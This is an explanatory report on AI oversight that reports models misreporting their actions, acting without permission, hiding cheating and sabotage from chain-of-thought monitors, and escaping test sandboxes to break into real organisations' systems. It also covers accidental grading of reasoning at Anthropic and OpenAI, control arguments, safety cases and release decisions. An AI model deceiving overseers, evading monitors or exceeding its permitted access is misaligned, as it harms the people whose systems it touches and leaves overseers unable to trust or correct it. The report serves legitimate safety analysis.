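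A smaller experiment had a similar outcome. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems and rewarded it for satisfying a monitor that checked its reasoning for signs of cheating. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then cheat in its answer. The researchers reduced this by adding a reward based on mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the answer. They also showed that nonzero mutual information does not guarantee that a monitor can detect misbehaviour.

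*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tests whether a reward of this kind can restore monitorability after other training has damaged it. Researchers had already rewarded models directly for a monitor's judgements, but the improvements could be small or limited to that monitor.

OpenAI recommended in 2025 that developers avoid putting strong optimization pressure on the chain of thought. A company that wants to show users a tidier version can have a separate model write a summary and leave the original unchanged for monitoring.

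### How Anthropic and OpenAI broke the rule

Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for its model Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error had given reward code, the software that computes scores, access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes (individual attempts at a task). The error affected three groups of tasks: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

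*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes two earlier breaches by Anthropic. A separate error had let graders see the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of its training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after finding the Opus 4.6 error, so that the same kind of mistake could not recur.

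Anthropic does not know whether the larger error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The 8% figure may overstate the pressure, because some of the code that received the reasoning may not have used it in scoring. For example, a program might only run a set of tests. But some of the reward code included preference models, which score text by how much people are likely to prefer it, and the reasoning could easily have affected their scores.

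One of Anthropic's evaluations did give a worrying result. In a test where a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Mythos Preview is also much more capable than those models, which may explain the increase without any effect from the graders. To find out, Anthropic would probably have to repeat the training without the error.

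Redwood accepts that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its argument that Mythos Preview was safe. Anthropic wrote that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. The breach therefore did little to weaken Anthropic's conclusion, but it was a problem for any outsider who hoped to rely on the reasoning.

Redwood's post, by contrast, praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the scoring. OpenAI's models often described their plans to misbehave, and Redwood had heard that staff there worked hard to maintain the rule. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had broken the rule too. Some of its language-model graders had read the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of trajectories (full records of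 single attempts). The models' seemingly candid reasoning had therefore been poor evidence that OpenAI had followed the rule.

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when training scores depend on graders with access to the model's reasoning, and found the breaches by running it on past training runs.

### What OpenAI's readings could rule out

OpenAI then looked for damage and concluded that there was probably little. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's two main lines of evidence.

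OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with "blind" graders that could not. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two blind graders with slightly different instructions did. OpenAI also tracked the monitorability score from Guan and colleagues' tests, which stayed roughly constant through the affected stages of training. It reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but did not rerun it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

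The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused, which is different from an 80% probability that the models are safe. For example, if the news had raised the reviewer's estimate of some risk from 5% to 10%, OpenAI's evidence would have brought it back down to 6%.

These readings could still miss effects that are too small or too narrow. Redwood suggests that two blind graders might disagree on about 3% of trajectories, so OpenAI's comparison could miss a grader that changed its score in 1% of cases because of the reasoning. To have an 80% chance of detecting an extra 0.1 percentage points of disagreement, OpenAI would need about 460,000 trajectories for each pair of graders. Even that many might not be enough, because another pair of blind graders might disagree 2% or 4% of the time, so the comparison has no exact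 baseline.

#### A very small share of a very large training run

Redwood's example shows how a small effect could matter. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote that it had a goal of gaining power, and the grader gave it a worse score for this. Suppose also that the reasoning made no difference to any other score. The share of all trajectories in which the model lost marks for its reasoning would then be

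$$0.015\times0.001=0.000015$$

or 15 in a million. (Redwood's post gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. That figure would be right if the model had mentioned the goal in 1% of the affected trajectories.)

Redwood guesses that the full training run may have used ten trillion tokens. At 15 in a million, about 150 million tokens would come from trajectories in which the model was penalized for revealing a bad goal. That could be enough for it to learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood argues that even this tiny share could involve more training than almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability declines. Redwood based that comparison on the larger, mistaken figure, so the argument is weaker than it looks, but the correction does not rule the scenario out.

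The monitorability score would hardly change in this scenario, because the model would still write openly about everything else. A steady score is therefore almost no evidence against this damage. It is much better evidence against broad damage, such as the model no longer mentioning cheating on its coding tasks.

The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similar goals at roughly 3%. OpenAI's staff also thought this unlikely, but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough trajectories to know that the model was not writing about such goals. Even if it had learned not to mention a bad goal, its reasoning would probably still have revealed any harmful action it attempted. The main harm would be that researchers missed evidence of the goal, and that later models trained partly on this one's outputs picked up the problem.

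OpenAI also ran experiments to see how much pressure it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties that OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. The reviewer found this compelling for those properties. But rare admissions of bad goals might disappear after much less training, and the reviewer asked OpenAI to test for that directly.

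How convincing OpenAI's case is depends partly on how much a reader trusts the company. The argument relies heavily on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer thought the case looked very reasonable to someone who assumes the missing facts are favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" to someone who suspects OpenAI of publishing only favourable evidence. OpenAI revised its post to answer the reviewer's most important questions.

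#### Why OpenAI kept the rule

OpenAI kept the rule even though its readings were reassuring. It had given the main reason in March 2025, when it warned that it would be hard in practice to measure when models start to hide their intentions. If a developer cannot reliably detect the damage, a good reading does not justify removing the protection. The breaches also involved a small share of training, so even a perfect reading would be weak evidence about the effects of grading every chain of thought.

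Dropping the rule would also bring little benefit. In the 2025 experiment, penalising bad reasoning improved the model's performance slightly, and OpenAI doubted that this was worth losing an effective way to monitor the model. Because the benefit was small and the loss might be undetectable, only a far more sensitive monitorability score could have changed the decision.

### Checking whether graders can see the reasoning

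Checking whether a grader received the reasoning is much easier than finding out what effect this had. Redwood suggests reading the exact input to the grader for 100 randomly chosen training samples. If a share $q$ of the inputs contains reasoning, the chance of finding at least one such input is $1-(1-q)^{100}$.

| Share of inputs that contain reasoning | Chance of finding one among 100 | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
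|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

Reading a random sample of inputs would almost certainly have caught Anthropic's larger error, as long as the reader knew that the inputs were not supposed to contain reasoning, but it is a poor way to find the smallest error. If a coding error affects every attempt at one kind of task, reading one input from each kind will find it, even if that kind of task is rare. Redwood also suggests looking more closely at the parts of training that influence the model most, such as the end, where the small Opus 4.6 error occurred.

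Another check is to alter the reasoning in a finished trajectory, leave everything else unchanged, and run the grader again. Some graders give slightly different scores when they read the same text twice, but if the score changes by more than that, the grader is reacting to the reasoning. A developer can automate this check and run it on a large scale.

This check could still miss a grader that reacts only to rare statements. A tester can reduce the problem by inserting such a statement, such as "I want to deceive my developer," into the model's reasoning. Checking whether the grader's input contains the reasoning avoids the problem, because text missing from the input cannot affect the grade.

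Redwood guesses that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process to prevent it would have taken one person about two weeks. It calls its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic wild speculation, so these figures could be far off. But even if the process took ten times as much work, it would probably cost less than repeating a large training run to learn what effect an error had had.

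Redwood suspects that many teams were building training tasks in parallel, with nobody responsible for checking all of them. If so, a developer could require every grader to get its input through one shared program that removes the reasoning. Inspectors would then need to examine only that program and confirm that no team had bypassed it.

### What the rule leaves open

A paper at ICLR 2026 found that training can change a model's reasoning even when graders score only its outputs. Redwood calls this effect "spillover". One likely cause is that the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit learned for answers can carry over. Redwood also thinks that Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answers, and sometimes do their thinking in the answer, where graders can see it.

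The reasoning also affects the answer that follows. If trajectories with bland reasoning more often end in high-scoring answers, training will make bland reasoning more common, even though the grader scores only the answers. A stricter ban on grading the reasoning can't prevent this, because the developer still has to score the answers.

The effects of a breach can also outlast the model in which it happened, because developers often train new models partly on text from older ones, and the new models can inherit the older ones' habits. Anthropic says that early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic had also filtered some of the training transcripts with tools that could read the reasoning.

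Redwood thinks it very plausible that spillover and inheritance matter more than OpenAI's small breach, and warns against focusing too much on accidental grading. In its post about Anthropic, one author guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that ordinary training contributes more to this than the accidents do. These are guesses, and they don't count against the rule, which takes little effort to follow and removes one source of pressure.

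The same author thinks that pressure on a model's reasoning mainly affects whether the model writes down thoughts it doesn't need to write down. Such pressure probably does less to help the model solve hard problems without writing. If that is right, monitors should keep working longest on tasks too difficult for the model to do without writing out its reasoning.

#### GPT-6 Astra

That protection shrinks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that it could conceal complex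 reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

Most of these results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. However, a developer who is less able to read a model's reasoning has less reason to trust its good behaviour in tests.

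OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an outside check by the UK's AI Security Institute, which estimated that Astra has a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on mathematics problems when it writes no reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. The institute had limited time, did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

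OpenAI's usual monitors read a model's actions as well as its reasoning. In some of the tests, these monitors still caught everything Astra did wrong. But The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as finding that Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol by this broader measure too. It also quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI as saying that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

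Korbak attributed the decline to Astra's greater intelligence rather than to direct pressure on its reasoning or a change in its architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post, disputes this. It points out that the decline was larger than the trend in earlier models suggested, and that OpenAI had previously found that more reinforcement learning reduced a model's control over its reasoning. Astra also uses a new technique that lets it do more computation without writing, although OpenAI says this has had little effect so far.

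The post's evidence is suggestive, but a trend across a few models does not precisely predict how the next one will behave. If OpenAI is right, that is worse for the rule, because a developer could follow it perfectly and still lose monitorability as its models improve. If some other design decision caused the decline, OpenAI may be able to reverse it. Either way, proof that no grader saw Astra's reasoning would not establish that the reasoning reveals Astra's intentions, so OpenAI has to measure that as well.

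Those measurements could mislead testers if a model wrote normally during tests and revealed less in use. In one set of tests, Astra was less monitorable when OpenAI told it to be less monitorable than when OpenAI told it to be more monitorable, while Sol's score hardly changed. Astra could not raise its score on request, which is somewhat reassuring, but a model would not need that ability to mislead testers in this way.

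### Test environments with an open connection

Developers test whether a model can break into computers by giving it fictional targets inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The isolation is a design measure, and it works only if the sandbox has no connection to the internet.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

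All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, a firm that builds and helps to run security tests. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest incident dated from April. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

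The three incidents involved six runs, about 1 in 23,500. Someone who read 100 random transcripts would have had a 0.4% chance of seeing any of those runs. The open connection was much easier to find, because anyone could have tried to reach an outside website from the test machine before the first run. Anthropic lists careful checks of every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

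The first review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic disclosed in a later assessment. The review had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

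The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* emphasises that all four incidents occurred in Irregular's environments. They resulted from a shared weakness, much like the failures of the engine panels bonded using the same faulty instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes them from an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

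#### When readable reasoning misled the investigators

In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning suggested that they had believed the real systems were part of the simulation. Anthropic later withdrew this claim for the most worrying case, in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

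The researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, then restarted the model from points in the transcript. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue. The company regrets making strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

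Anthropic also tested whether new monitors that read the chain of thought would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. A monitor that blocked harmful actions as they happened did catch this behaviour reliably. So a model's reasoning can be easy to read and still be a poor guide to what the model is doing.

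#### An alert that did not stop the test

OpenAI's sandbox failed differently. Its barrier had a flaw that nobody knew about, so a simple connection test might well have shown nothing wrong. OpenAI needed someone to notice unusual activity and stop the run.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on 11 July. On-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Hugging Face later detected the attack on its own systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, OpenAI did not confirm that its models were responsible until about ten days after the intrusion.

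METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis of the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked both groups to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The decision on 27 June fell outside that period, so the public account of it comes mainly from OpenAI.

### How long the faults went unseen

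| Fault | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reward code could see reasoning | Through the training of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Anthropic disclosed it in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's graders could see reasoning | Through parts of the training of several released models | OpenAI ran an automatic scan of past training |
| Irregular's test environments had internet access | At least from January to July 2026 | Anthropic reviewed its transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |
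| OpenAI's agents acted outside their intended limits | At least two weeks before the attack | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and Hugging Face later detected the attack |

The open connections and misconfigured graders could last for months because they did not stop anything from working. A grader that can see the reasoning still produces plausible scores, and a sandbox with an internet connection still runs the test, so staff had no reason to investigate unless they checked the configuration. Anthropic checked its sandboxes only after a competitor's failure became public, and its pre-release tests had not shown that its models would behave so badly on the open internet.

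At OpenAI, the alert came in time but staff misjudged it, so better configuration checks would not have been enough. A developer also needs a rule, agreed beforehand, about which alerts stop a run. In its incident report, published on 26 August, OpenAI promised stronger network protections, regular automated security tests, a centralised response to incidents and more monitoring of chains of thought. Eight days later, it released Astra and disclosed that Astra's chain of thought had become harder to monitor.

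## Safety cases and company decisions: when evaluation results are accepted as evidence

When OpenAI released Astra, it knew that its graders had seen reasoning they should not have seen and that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. A developer in that position has to decide whether its other evidence is good enough. OpenAI has since started writing safety cases for this purpose.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot break into a well-defended network". The evidence might be a test result, and the argument explains why that result supports the claim. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases, thinks nobody can mathematically guarantee an AI system's safety in the real world. It says a safety case should ideally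 put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages.

### Three arguments for safety

Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe the main arguments a developer can make in a safety case. The developer can argue that the system cannot cause a given harm (inability), that safeguards would stop it even if it tried (control), or that it could cause the harm but will not (trustworthiness). Grey and Segerie's *Safety by Measurement* (2025) sorts evaluations into matching types, which test capability, control and propensity (what a model tends to do).

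| Argument | Evaluation results it needs | Assumptions that link the results to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities | The testers thought of every important route to the harm, and got as much out of the model as an attacker, or the model itself, could |
| Control | Failed attempts to get past the safeguards | The attempts were at least as good as real ones, and the safeguards in use are the ones that the testers attacked |
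| Trustworthiness | Little or no misbehaviour in tests and in use | The model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, including in situations that the tests left out |

Developers used to rely mostly on inability arguments. In Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR said that companies implicitly used low benchmark scores to justify safety. But scores were rising quickly. LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts scored with internet access. A high score does not show that a model can help someone make a weapon, but its developer can no longer cite a low score as evidence of safety. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that inability arguments would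 fail within a year.

A control argument starts by assuming that the model is trying to cause harm. Shlegeris compares this to a bank, which expects a few of its tellers to be dishonest and makes it hard for them to steal. Red-teamers devise ways for the model to defeat the safeguards, such as pretending to be safe during tests, and check whether it can carry them out. The developer then does not need to know the model's intentions, but it does need to know the limits of the model's abilities, because a safeguard that stops a weak attempt may not stop a stronger one.

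Trustworthiness arguments are hard to support with tests alone, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Developers therefore look for other evidence too. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research assess whether its models could secretly work against it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

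- Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about training depends on how OpenAI built the models, so Apollo will examine training data and records as well as test results. If the other three claims held but training had rewarded subversion, good test results would be much less reassuring.

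A developer can also change its safety argument as a model moves towards release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. The model needs access to more tools and data once employees or customers have it, so alignment and controls on the wider system matter more.

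### One argument, step by step

The argument below is illustrative, but the times in it come from OpenAI's disclosures. The claim is that a model will not break into another organisation's computers during a training run.

| Step in the argument | Where a design measure enters | Where a test result enters |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet | Sandboxes, virtual machines and a network cut off from the internet | OpenAI's strongest models try to get out |
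| If it gets out, a monitor raises an alert within about 30 minutes | Automatic monitoring of all frontier training runs | OpenAI replays a past escape and times the alert |
| Staff stop the run within another 30 minutes, unless they establish that the alert is false | A rule about when to pause, and a central control that stops further output within 35 seconds | Staff could time a drill |
| The model needs more than an hour to break in anywhere | None | The agents in the July attack took more than 30 hours |

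According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI ran the recorded Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. This replay is less convincing than it first appears, because OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident and so knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

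A real escape in September is better evidence. A model reached the internet through a fault in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Still, one replay and one real escape are a very small sample, and it excludes any escape that nobody noticed.

The model in September managed to query a public chatbot, so the monitoring cannot support a claim that the model will never contact the outside world. It might still support the claim that OpenAI would stop a break-in.

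To put a number on the argument, a developer has to combine the steps. Suppose a model escapes in 5% of runs, the monitor misses 10% of escapes, and staff wrongly dismiss 10% of alerts. The chance of an escape that nobody stops is then

$$0.05\times(0.1+0.9\times0.1)\approx 1\%$$

This assumes the failures are independent. A model good enough to escape may also be unusually good at evading the monitor. If the monitor misses half of these escapes, the chance rises to almost 3%. The assumption about staff isn't pessimistic either. Two weeks before the July attack, OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert.

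The estimate of how long a break-in takes is the least certain part, because it comes from one incident and later models may be faster. No design safeguard covers this step, so OpenAI would have to keep measuring how quickly its models can attack real systems.

### Why a low score does not set an upper limit

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the best-known argument against relying on inability. Barnett and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. Like CeSIA, they argue that evaluations can set a lower limit on what a model can do but not an upper one, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have found everything it can do.

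Their main example of weak elicitation is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of software flaws of a certain kind in one test and 71% when other researchers gave it better tools. A model that fails at a dangerous task today may also learn the missing part from material in a user's prompt.

How much this matters depends on who would cause the harm. If the worry is misuse, testers only have to get more out of the model than an attacker would, not find everything it can do. A developer can help by giving them advantages, such as a version without safety training or permission to train the model further. The argument fails if attackers can get the same advantages, as they could if the developer published the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or someone stole them. Testers might also outperform amateurs but not a government's intelligence service.

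If the worry is that the model itself will act against its developer, testers would need to find nearly everything it can do. Training it on examples of a dangerous skill can reveal that skill, but only if people already have examples. For example, nobody can train a model on a type of security flaw that humans have not discovered, even though the model might discover it.

Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that tests of current models can predict what future models will be able to do. Developers often look for a precursor, an easier skill that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop when they see it. A model probably learns basic programming before it can write code with a well-hidden back door, but the second skill may follow before the next test, or both may appear at once. If a model could escape control during training, a test at the end of training would come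 too late.

#### Declaring the assumptions

A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), lists what must be true before a low score can support a safety claim. For an existing model, the testers must have considered all the relevant routes to harm, chosen tasks that measure the danger, and brought out the model's abilities. Forecasts about future models require seven assumptions, including that the precursor ability must appear before the dangerous one and that developers are tracking everything that makes models more capable.

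A low score is reassuring only if the tested task is a necessary part of the dangerous work, an assumption that is easy to overlook. Suppose testers ask a model to correct laboratory instructions because they cannot safely ask it to help make a virus. If an attacker could manage without that skill, perhaps by hiring a technician, the model might fail the test and still be dangerous.

Under one proposal, regulators would require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and outside experts would review the justifications. Development of high-risk systems would stop unless the reviewers judged that the assumptions hold with very high probability.

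A regulator who applied this rule literally might have to halt development of any high-risk system whose safety case assumes that testers have found all of the model's autonomous capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart say it is currently unclear how anyone could justify that assumption. Some people would welcome a halt, but it would make the proposal much more than a transparency measure. A developer could also use a control argument, but this would not avoid the problem entirely, because the developer would still need to know which capabilities its safeguards must handle.

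#### A limited claim with a margin and a date

The reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that a developer rarely needs an absolute upper limit. It may need only a claim such as "attackers with a month and 100,000 dollars will not get useful help from this version before next June". Their own account of misuse allows such a claim, provided the testers are better than the attackers.

Such a claim needs a margin for weak elicitation, similar to a guard band. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80% on some test. If past retests with better tools raised scores by at most 10 points, the developer could accept models that score up to 70%. If better tools also add about 10 points every six months, and the claim must hold for a year, the limit falls to 50%. But if the developer must allow for a jump of 66 points, as with GPT-4 Turbo, the limit is 14% even before allowing for time.

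The conclusion also has to expire when the system changes. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes attaching each piece of evidence to one exact configuration, with an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. For example, if a company gives its customer-service agent a new payment tool, the evidence about payments lapses, but evidence about unrelated functions may still stand. Under this scheme, an unresolved question never counts as a sign of safety. Srivastava is an independent researcher, and nobody has yet tested whether the scheme improves decisions.

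This reply works well for misuse by ordinary attackers, because developers can compare their testers with people of known skill. It works less well for a model that hides what it can do. Past retests show how much testers missed with poor tools, which may be very different from how much a model could conceal. To claim that such a model is safe, a developer also needs evidence about safeguards or training.

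### When doubt led to safeguards

OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, set out in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), allow it to act before it is sure. The framework sets two levels. A model is at the High level if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is at the Critical level if it could create new ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards during development too.

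In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could use a web browser and a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry, and added the safeguards for that level. It did this although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm, which was the threshold.

With this rating, OpenAI stopped relying on an inability argument for ChatGPT agent, so its case for release depended on whether the safeguards worked. The rating did not mean that the agent had failed a test. Relying on safeguards instead is often sensible because people could die if needed safeguards are missing, whereas unnecessary ones mainly cost money and inconvenience users whose harmless questions are refused.

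By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a high risk. If a developer applies the High safeguards regardless of the test result, the test is useful mainly for designing those safeguards or detecting that a model is approaching the Critical level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This mattered even though the model was not yet on sale, because the Critical level requires safeguards during development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Many of its training and testing jobs remained paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. The monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the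 computing needed for the activity it covered.

OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training in which graders score the model's attempts at tasks) while it gathered more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August.

OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, so waiting for a definite result would have left several weeks of development without the extra protection. An unnecessary precaution is harder to recognise, because the safeguards stay on and nobody finds out whether the model would have caused harm without them. The Astra case therefore doesn't show how often doubt of this kind is justified.

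### When companies relied on the readings

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. This is an inability argument, so it needs the assumptions in *Declare and Justify*. Anthropic must have tested the right skills, and tested them at least as well as the attackers it is worried about could.

One company could treat doubt as a reason for safeguards while another treated a reading as good enough because the two decisions concerned different thresholds. A test that is too imprecise to settle a close case can still be good enough when the model is far from the threshold. Anthropic itself had done both in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and in the same decision it ruled out the need for the next level.

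A passing result should therefore come with an estimate of that distance. A result below the threshold is weak evidence if slightly better tools could put the model above it, but much stronger evidence if skilled testers with every advantage could not get the model close. It also becomes weaker evidence as people find better ways to use the model, so the developer has reason to say when it will test again.

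#### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The same month, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of a failing evaluation result. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. She said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

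Accepting a failing result of this kind requires fewer assumptions than accepting a pass. A model that misleads users in tests can mislead users, whether or not the testers missed something worse. Testers still need to check that the test was fair, since a model may misbehave because it misunderstood what they wanted, but weak elicitation cannot account for the failure. OpenAI also did not need an exact failure rate, because a clearly worse result than the previous model's was enough to justify waiting.

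The comparison with GPT-6 Astra has a weakness, however, because a new model that is no worse than its predecessor can still be unsafe if the predecessor was. A developer that judges each model only against its predecessor could also accept a series of declines, each too small to stop a release, but a fixed limit would prevent this.

The decision is also an imperfect test of how much OpenAI will give up for safety. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. An agent that misreports its work is a poor product as well as a risk. OpenAI might find it harder to withhold a model that customers loved and that failed only a test for a rare danger.

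OpenAI hopes to reuse the same base model, the version before this stage of training, for future GPT-6 models. If OpenAI trains one of them until it passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, those tests will lose much of their value as evidence, and OpenAI will need new ones.

The shelving is some evidence that the tests work. OpenAI has shown that the tests can detect at least one kind of misalignment in a model it wanted to release, rather than in one that researchers had deliberately made misbehave. A later pass is therefore somewhat better evidence that a model isn't openly dishonest or overreaching, but it adds little evidence that the model behaves well when it believes nobody is watching.

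### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Developers usually write a safety case to support a decision to deploy a system, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes. By September 2026, undeployed OpenAI models had attacked real systems, and the company proposed starting the safety case earlier.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It accepts that they will be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

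The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed measures, which cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use.

- **Alignment:** Developers should check their training data and correct tasks that reward cheating. They should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, keep graders from seeing the chain of thought, and track how often models recognise tests. If recognition passes a set threshold, this should block further progress.
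- **Containment:** They should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes using versions of the model from the training run. They should also attack every service that the model can touch, and store records of its actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring:** They should watch for misbehaviour as it happens, using a system designed to miss as little as possible. A serious alert should reach an on-call person and be able to pause the run automatically.

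The threshold for recognising tests makes passing depend on a measurement, and developers could pass by training away the comments that reveal recognition, much as OpenAI's 2025 penalty trained away admissions of cheating. The rule about graders should help, but only if developers also avoid selecting models because they don't make these comments.

The automatic pause is easier to defend because it does not require anyone to prove that the model is dangerous, and it rules out continuing by default when nobody has answered an alert.

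#### Who gets to say no

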